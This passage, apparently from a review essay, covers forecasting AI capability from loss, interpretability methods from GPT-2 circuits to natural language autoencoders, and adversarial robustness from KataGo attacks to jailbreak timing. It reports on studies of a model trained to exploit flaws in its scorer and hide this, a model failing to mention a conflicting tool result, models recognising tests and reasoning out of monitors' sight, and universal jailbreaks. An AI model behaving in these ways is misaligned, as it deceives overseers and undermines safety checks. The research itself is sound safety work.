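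Forecasters also have to predict small error rates accurately. If they predict an error rate of 1% per step but the true rate could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, the chance of success on a 50-step task could be between 47% and 78%. For the same model on a 500-step task, it could be between 0.05% and 8%, which is too imprecise to be useful. For a better model with a predicted error rate of 0.1%, also uncertain by half in either direction, the 500-step range would again be 47% to 78%. Longer tasks are therefore harder to forecast for a given model, but not necessarily for a model good enough to do them, provided that forecasters can predict its lower error rate with the same proportional accuracy.

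The steps in a real task are not independent either. An agent can notice a mistake and go back, which raises its chances of success, or it can misunderstand the task at the start and get every later step wrong.

Some jumps in performance seem to remain when the scoring rule changes. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models from 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same data and compared their loss with their results on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, which suggests that loss can help predict performance. On several of the harder tasks, however, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The probability of an exact answer depends on the loss for that answer, and the average loss over all text can fall for a long time without raising that probability.

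### How often test scores follow a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks. Scores improved predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, jumped, moved erratically or showed no trend, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could turn one pattern into another. Krajewski and colleagues (2025) found more predictable scaling in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They kept the ratio of training text to model size constant and fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy, which described results on several popular tests for models of up to 17 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible if prediction works when developers keep the training recipe fixed and measure accuracy on a convenient scale,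 but often fails otherwise.

Developers rarely keep the training recipe fixed. Ivanov estimates that capability keeps rising at a fixed loss, so a forecaster in 2025 who relied on loss alone would have underestimated the models of 2026. The estimate comes from a formula that predicts the scores of 19 reasoning models from their base models' loss and their release dates. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, but Ivanov fitted it to models that already existed.

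Test scores may also be predictable because the tests resemble the training data. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) found that models scored higher on widely used tests when the words in those tests were common in their training data. If this is why a score follows a curve, the curve is of little use for predicting how a model will handle work unlike anything in its training data.

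### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not suggest where the first limit should be, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on superintelligence and for safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

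Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it sums up many abilities in one number and does not saturate as ordinary tests do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI considers potentially risky, and a sharp fall could warn them of abilities nobody has tested for yet.

OpenAI's figures also show how a trend can break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the company's results for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Extending the old line by nine months would have given a predicted fall of 0.017, but the new line gives 0.117. The scaling law could still hold, because it relates loss to computation for one training method and does not predict what developers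 will do next year. A trend over calendar time, such as METR's for the length of tasks models can complete, also depends on how much developers spend and what they invent.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using little test text. Another objection is that OpenAI measures loss on code, which recent training has concentrated on. Ivanov's results count against this objection, because they differed little whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture.

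Training computation has also become a poor guide to what a model will do. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold at which laws in California and New York treat a model as a frontier model. It also reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms now drive capability so strongly that total computation is less informative about a model than its loss. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Every change of method changes the constants in the power law, so developers have to run the small experiments again.

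Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. The first objection, that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, applies to Anthropic's models as well as to the OpenAI models compared earlier. Anthropic's own measures give these figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
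| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Across the whole table, models with lower loss tend to have higher capability, but the relation is loose from one row to the next. Loss fell by 0.010 from Fable 5.1 to the August model, and the index rose by 1.2 points. From the August model to Fable 5.2, loss fell by only 0.001, but the index rose by 3.6 points.

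Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's (2026) *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. The lack of an upper bound matters more for assurance than the size of the errors, because a developer needs one to argue that a model is too weak to do some harm. Although a low loss can be a reason for concern, a high loss cannot show that a model is safe, because later training may add abilities that the loss did not reveal.

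Another objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without harming the final product. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or use a training objective other than predicting the next fragment. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. In an extreme case given by Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Making a product score badly on a broad index of capability is much less attractive, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

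Kaplan also fears that a cap on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. By contrast, OpenAI worries that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. Kaplan concedes that this is happening but thinks monitors can improve along with the models.

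His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. This is a sensible response to the weakness of any single forecast, but it adds work, most of which can't be done until the model exists.

### Consistent and random errors

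A developer might predict how capable a model will be and still have no idea how it will behave when it fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in an Anthropic study called *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether stronger models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same problem many times and split the error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

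Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. The study calls the share of error due to variance "incoherence" and uses similar formulas for answers that are not numbers.

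Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step optimisation method. In every setting, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on hard ones. In the optimisation experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

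Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If squared bias falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, total error falls by four fifths, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. In a critique on LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that larger models were more coherent in most of the study's settings and that its publicity emphasised the exceptions. RobertM also argued that the technical measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, and that the results do not support conclusions about how future AI will fail. The objection to the measure seems largely right. A chess player can vary the opening from game to game while trying to win every time, and variation in exam answers is similarly weak evidence about whether a model has goals.

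The split is still useful for planning tests. One run exposes a fault that occurs every time, but a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one that occurs at random in a tenth of runs. Random errors are easier to correct, though. If three independent attempts each have a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a bias that the attempts share, and it can't help with an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

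In Anthropic's audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger bases had lower misalignment scores, which are better. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Four models from one company are too few to establish a forecasting law, but they are evidence against the idea that conduct must get worse as models get stronger.

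### What an average leaves out

Developers can use a forecast of a model's average loss to support claims about that loss and to estimate roughly when they should have stronger safeguards ready. They can also use it to check the training run, since a model that misses its predicted loss may have a fault in its data or code.

A forecast of a model's average loss cannot support a claim about rare events. Suppose two models are identical except on one fragment in a million, where the first gives the right continuation a probability of 50% and the second gives it one in a million. The second model's loss is about 13 nats higher on that fragment, but its average loss is only 0.000013 higher, which would not show up in figures published to three decimal places. If that fragment decides whether an agent deletes a customer's files, the difference matters more than average loss, yet even a perfect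 forecast of the published figures would not reveal it. Developers would have to look for the failure directly, either by extrapolating from near misses or by running many trials. About three million trials without a failure would give them 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

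## Explaining a model's internal computations, from GPT-2 to frontier models

A developer who understood how a model computes its answers could find some rare failures by examining the computation, without waiting for them to happen. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour in terms of that computation. The developer has every weight and can record every intermediate result, but working out what these numbers mean is hard, and the effort required depends heavily on how much of the model the explanation has to cover.

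### One sentence pattern in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If a sentence mentions that Mary and John went to the store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. A person could find the answer by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one left. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

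GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. To find which heads contributed to the preference for "Mary", Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output on the Mary-and-John sentence with its output on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names. If the preference shrank, the head had been carrying useful information. They started with the heads that act directly on the output and worked backwards to the heads that feed them.

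The resulting circuit, meaning the part of the network responsible for one behaviour, has 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use that signal to turn the name mover heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. This is close to the rule a person might use. A few heads make "Mary" a less likely output, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

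To test the explanation, the researchers switched off every head outside the circuit by fixing its output at an average value. The full model scored "Mary" 3.56 higher than "John" on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that score difference, reproducing 87% of it.

A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. If a model has two identical mechanisms for the same job, a researcher who finds only one can reproduce the behaviour perfectly without learning about the other. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy when they switched off all the name mover heads. The preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

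The researchers then set a stricter test, in which the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to try. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced only small differences. But a search for bad cases found sets that made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original effect. The explanation was therefore incomplete, and most of these sets had no obvious meaning. The researchers also left largely unexplained the network's other main components, the layers of neurons between the attention layers.

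The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. An extra sentence about Mary raised the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

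### From 144 attention heads to 5,120

Wang and colleagues also briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. Again, only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of them did not read from the two names, so the mechanism seemed more complicated.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They gave multiple-choice questions to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, to learn how it finds the matching letter once it has identified the right answer. The usual methods for locating the important components still worked at this scale and identified a small set.

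It was harder to explain what those components did. Some heads picked out the correct letter, apparently in part by tracking its position in the list, so that B counted as "the second item". This explanation worked reasonably well for answers labelled A to D, but it covered only part of what the heads did when the researchers used random letters.

The two studies used different tasks, so their results can't show how quickly explanation gets harder. But they suggest that locating components scales better than understanding them. Trying every head once takes about 20,000 times as much computation in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small, because Chinchilla has 36 times as many heads and each run takes about 560 times as much computation. This is still feasible because a computer does the search. People have to work out what each component does, and they had only partly succeeded even with GPT-2.

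### Sparse autoencoders

Designers build a network from heads and neurons, but nothing guarantees that each one has a single function. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks spread each concept over many neurons, which lets them represent more concepts than they have neurons. This idea is known as superposition.

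A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in a text and rewrites it as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

state ≈ a₁ × (entry 1) + a₂ × (entry 2) + a₃ × (entry 3) + …

Almost all of the weights a₁, a₂, a₃, … must be zero. Training adjusts the dictionary so that a few entries, called features, reproduce the state as closely as possible. In a sentence about a bridge in the fog, the active features might stand for bridges, San Francisco and weather. Nobody chooses these concepts in advance, so someone has to label each feature after training by reading the texts that activate it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

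Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of three sizes, and many features in the larger ones never became active:

| Features in dictionary | Never active | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

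Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical point in a text, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's state. The largest dictionary still lacked features for much of what the model knew. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of features this way would take far more computation than training the model had taken.

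*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. Better training methods reduced the share of unused features to 7%, so the waste shown in the table was avoidable. But the dictionary still left out information that GPT-4 uses. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's internal state with the dictionary's version of it, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

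Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of scale directly. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly than in smaller models. This is the best evidence that a complete inventory of a model's concepts takes more resources to build as the model grows. But reconstruction error measures how well the features reproduce the model's internal state, not how well anyone understands those features.

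### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's circuit tracing method, which examines how a model combines concepts, something an inventory of them does not explain. The method replaces part of each layer with features and maps how they influence one another on a single prompt. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active and promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

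Anthropic estimates that the method gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting the map for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours, and the map captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Assuming three hours per prompt, each success took about 12 hours on average. At that rate, one person working full time would need about six years to explain a thousand prompts.

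The explanations also cover fewer inputs than before. The GPT-2 circuit applies to every sentence of one pattern, but a circuit tracing map applies to only one prompt. To learn whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts, researchers have to trace those too.

### Are the parts of larger models harder to read?

The hours people spend on this work would matter less if AI could do the reading. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron and briefly described what the neuron responds to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other texts, and the description was scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Most of the descriptions were poor. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable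 neurons at about 1.7% by its most generous measure.

The OpenAI researchers found that descriptions scored lower as the model under study got larger, but higher as the model writing them got stronger. A fixed explainer would therefore describe larger models less well, but developers can use each new model to explain the next. The 2023 results don't show whether explainers will improve fast enough to offset the growth of the models they describe.

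In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret image models. Participants saw pictures that activated part of a model strongly and others that activated it weakly, then said which of two new pictures would activate it more. In more than 130,000 answers covering nine models, neither larger models nor more training data made the task easier. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The newest models seemed somewhat harder, but the researchers found no steady decline in interpretability with size.

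Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that networks are tangled at all. GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) supplied much of the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on flaws in its design. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret, and retrained versions stayed easy to interpret across a 300-fold range of sizes. For Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain mysterious.

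If this is right, much of the difficulty came from poor tools and old designs. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on leading models whose designs are secret.

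*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers some support. It describes a neuron that promotes the word "John" for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts if one looks only at what activates it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

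Even if every neuron can be interpreted, a larger model has more of them to interpret. Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the relevant neurons in one open model raised its loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each point in a text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

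The largest Gemma 3 model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the elasticity of neurons to parameters is about 0.65. The number of neurons to interpret therefore grows with model size, but more slowly than the number of parameters. Parameter count is only a rough proxy for capability, and the neuron count leaves out the work of understanding how neurons interact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

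AI agents could take over more of this work, but they are easy to overrate because an agent that can repeat a well-known explanation may be unable to find a new one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary-and-John circuit down to the numbers of individual heads. The answer refers to published work on the circuit but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

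### Translating internal activity into text

A newer approach has a language model describe the internal state in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under study. The first receives a state in place of a word in its prompt and describes that state. The second reconstructs the state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructed states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the original states.

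This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Without preparatory training on summaries written by Claude, the first copy produced nonsense. The two copies could also have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

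They also checked whether the descriptions matched something that affects the model's behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line of a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into states and added the difference between them to the model's own state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

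Nobody can check claims about a model's thoughts against a known answer, but the descriptions also include claims about the text the model has read, and those are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false, and that this share stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. These patterns may also hold for claims about the model's thoughts, but the researchers could not test that.

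The method worked on three Claude models of different strength. Opus 4.6 had less accurate reconstructions than the two smaller models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests for information known to be present. The comparison is weak because the amount of training differed between models, but it gives no sign that translation stops working as models get stronger.

Another kind of translator answers questions about a model's internal states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained a modified copy of a model to take those states and a question as input. This suits an investigator who already suspects something, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes stated made-up explanations with complete confidence.

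An oracle's answer also comes with no indication of how certain it is, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep those that agree, though repeated samples can share a mistake. An oracle may also omit a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles that can't put particular concepts into words, even though the model's state may contain the information.

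Training the translator takes little computation compared with training a leading model, but using it everywhere takes a lot. For Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model, the main stage of training the translator took 16 graphics processors a day and a half, or about 576 processor-hours. Each description is about 500 word fragments long, so describing every point in a 10,000-fragment transcript produces about five million fragments, which the researchers consider roughly the practical limit. Both parts of the translator are copies or near-copies of the model under study, so each description takes more computation when the model is larger.

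### Narrow questions and complete explanations

These tools are most useful when an investigator wants to explain one odd behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before any obvious clue appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English but their answers had not, and they found such examples without needing to understand the rest of the model.

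In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions quickly suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers used circuit tracing, a slower method, only to check this hypothesis, and the results supported it. Similar descriptions can provide evidence that a model recognises a test.

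Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The agents could identify the root cause without seeing the training data when they had access to the translator. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

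Some narrow questions can be answered with even less. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a tool that reads out concepts at a given layer with a single fixed linear calculation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes using individual neurons to detect harmful text with no extra training. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A few thousand labels may therefore be more useful than an explanation of the model for a question as specific as whether a text is harmful.

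The largest interpretability teams have shifted toward practical safety work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

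Lindsey thinks translation into text is tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that any monitor that reads text can read the tools' output, which is a practical advantage. The team does not yet think the tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the false claims in the Opus 4.6 descriptions.

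Rising capability is one reason for the change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so monitors that read the written reasoning may catch less. Developers then need an internal check that a weaker model would not have needed. Greater capability can therefore increase the total work of assurance even if the internal check itself gets no harder.

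Asking narrow questions also reduces the work mainly when the goal is to find problems. A single suspicious description can start an investigation, but showing that a model has no hidden goal requires knowing that the tools would have found one if it existed. Wang and colleagues could not fully check for missing parts even in an explanation of how GPT-2 handles one sentence pattern. Until someone can fully check for missing parts in explanations of a much larger model, failing to find a problem with these tools is weak evidence that there is none.

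## Average skill and worst-case failure in Go programs and language models

Testers can also look for hidden failures by trying to cause them, and may find in a day what years of ordinary use would never reveal. If skill alone protected a system from such attempts, every gain in capability would also make it more robust. The board game Go is a good place to check this, because the best programs play far better than any person and every game already has an opponent trying to win.

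### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself, which took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. It searches ahead before each move and gets stronger the more it searches. About 64 search steps per move are enough to make it superhuman.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first took 20.4 processor-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo with its search switched off. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points under the rules used for computer Go.

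The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker against the patched version. This attacker gets KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It beat the original KataGo in over 99% of games when KataGo played without search, 97% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% when it used 10 million. Extra strength therefore helped, but KataGo still lost most games even with some 2,400 times as much search.

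Both attackers lose to amateurs, so they have found blind spots in KataGo without learning to play Go well. Human experts can copy the ring strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

If KataGo won 3,000 straight games against professionals, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it loses to them less than once in a thousand games. But the calculation assumes that future games come from the same source as the test games. An attacker chooses its own positions, so KataGo could have that record and still lose 97% of its games against an attacker. This matters a great deal for a system that somebody would profit from breaking, though hardly at all for a program that people use to practise Go.

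### Three defences that did not hold

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. Tseng, McLean and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when they trained that attacker further against the new version, the attacker's win rate rose to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence.

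Another attacker found a trick that involved no ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 search steps, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. The developer added positions from the newer attacks as well, but another ring attack then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against. The last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search. That attacker had used 26% as much computation as the defender.

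A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions did better at lower levels of search. It won 81% of games at 512 steps with less than 5% of the defender's computation. At 256 steps it was winning over 60% after 500 processor-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. But with more search, the hardened KataGo was harder to beat than the old version, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

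The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the weakness. The researchers trained the first Go program of this kind to reach professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never create the positions that would expose its mistake.

To a person, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned each variant separately. A tester who checked the repaired program against the known attack would have seen a perfect record, but that record was good evidence about only one attacker. People usually want assurance that no low-effort attack exists. Proving this is feasible only for much smaller networks, so for larger ones someone has to fund a determined search, and the evidence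 comes from that search failing.

### Model size and adversarial training

Go offers only a few comparisons between weaker and stronger systems. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared many more, using language models from the Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion) families. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive, because failures on these are unambiguous. An automated attack altered the input without changing the right answer, and it succeeded if a model that had answered correctly then answered wrongly.

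Increasing size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another that was less than one-fiftieth its size. On a task about word lengths, size made no visible difference. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measured how much computing attacks on Qwen2.5 models required, also found that the benefit of scale depended on the type of attack.

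These tasks are so easy that the results are better evidence about the effect of size than of skill. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, and the largest 99%. On a separate test of whether models refuse harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, which seems to work better on larger ones.

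They then studied adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the altered inputs to its training data with the right answers, and repeat. Five rounds cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round required more. Larger models also resisted a slightly modified attack better, although no model reliably resisted one that differed a lot.

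Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender uses more compute for training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate, so the attacker gains if both double. The elasticity of attack compute with respect to defence compute was therefore below 1. If it were 0.5 (an invented figure), a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

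However, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and if that continued, a large enough model would take more resources to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the study had about a hundredth as many parameters as today's leading ones. The researchers also tested just one kind of defence, which they say is not the most efficient available.

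A tester looking for failures needs as much computation as an attacker, so the same results bear on how much computation assurance takes. In both families, larger models took more computation to attack, and the amount needed usually grew faster than the computation used for training. This benefits users, but a tester with a fixed amount of computation will find fewer of the faults that remain.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

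To prevent misuse, companies train their strongest models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts look for universal jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found one in every system they tested. For requests about biological misuse, an expert jailbroke one leading system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a newly invented attack.

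Under a fixed standard, such as withstanding ten hours of expert attack, the test would never take more than ten hours, however good the safeguards became. But the time needed to measure how long each model actually holds out would have risen fortyfold in six months.

Progress was also uneven. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects than on biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the times at 10 minutes for other subjects and 5 hours for biology. It also reported that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

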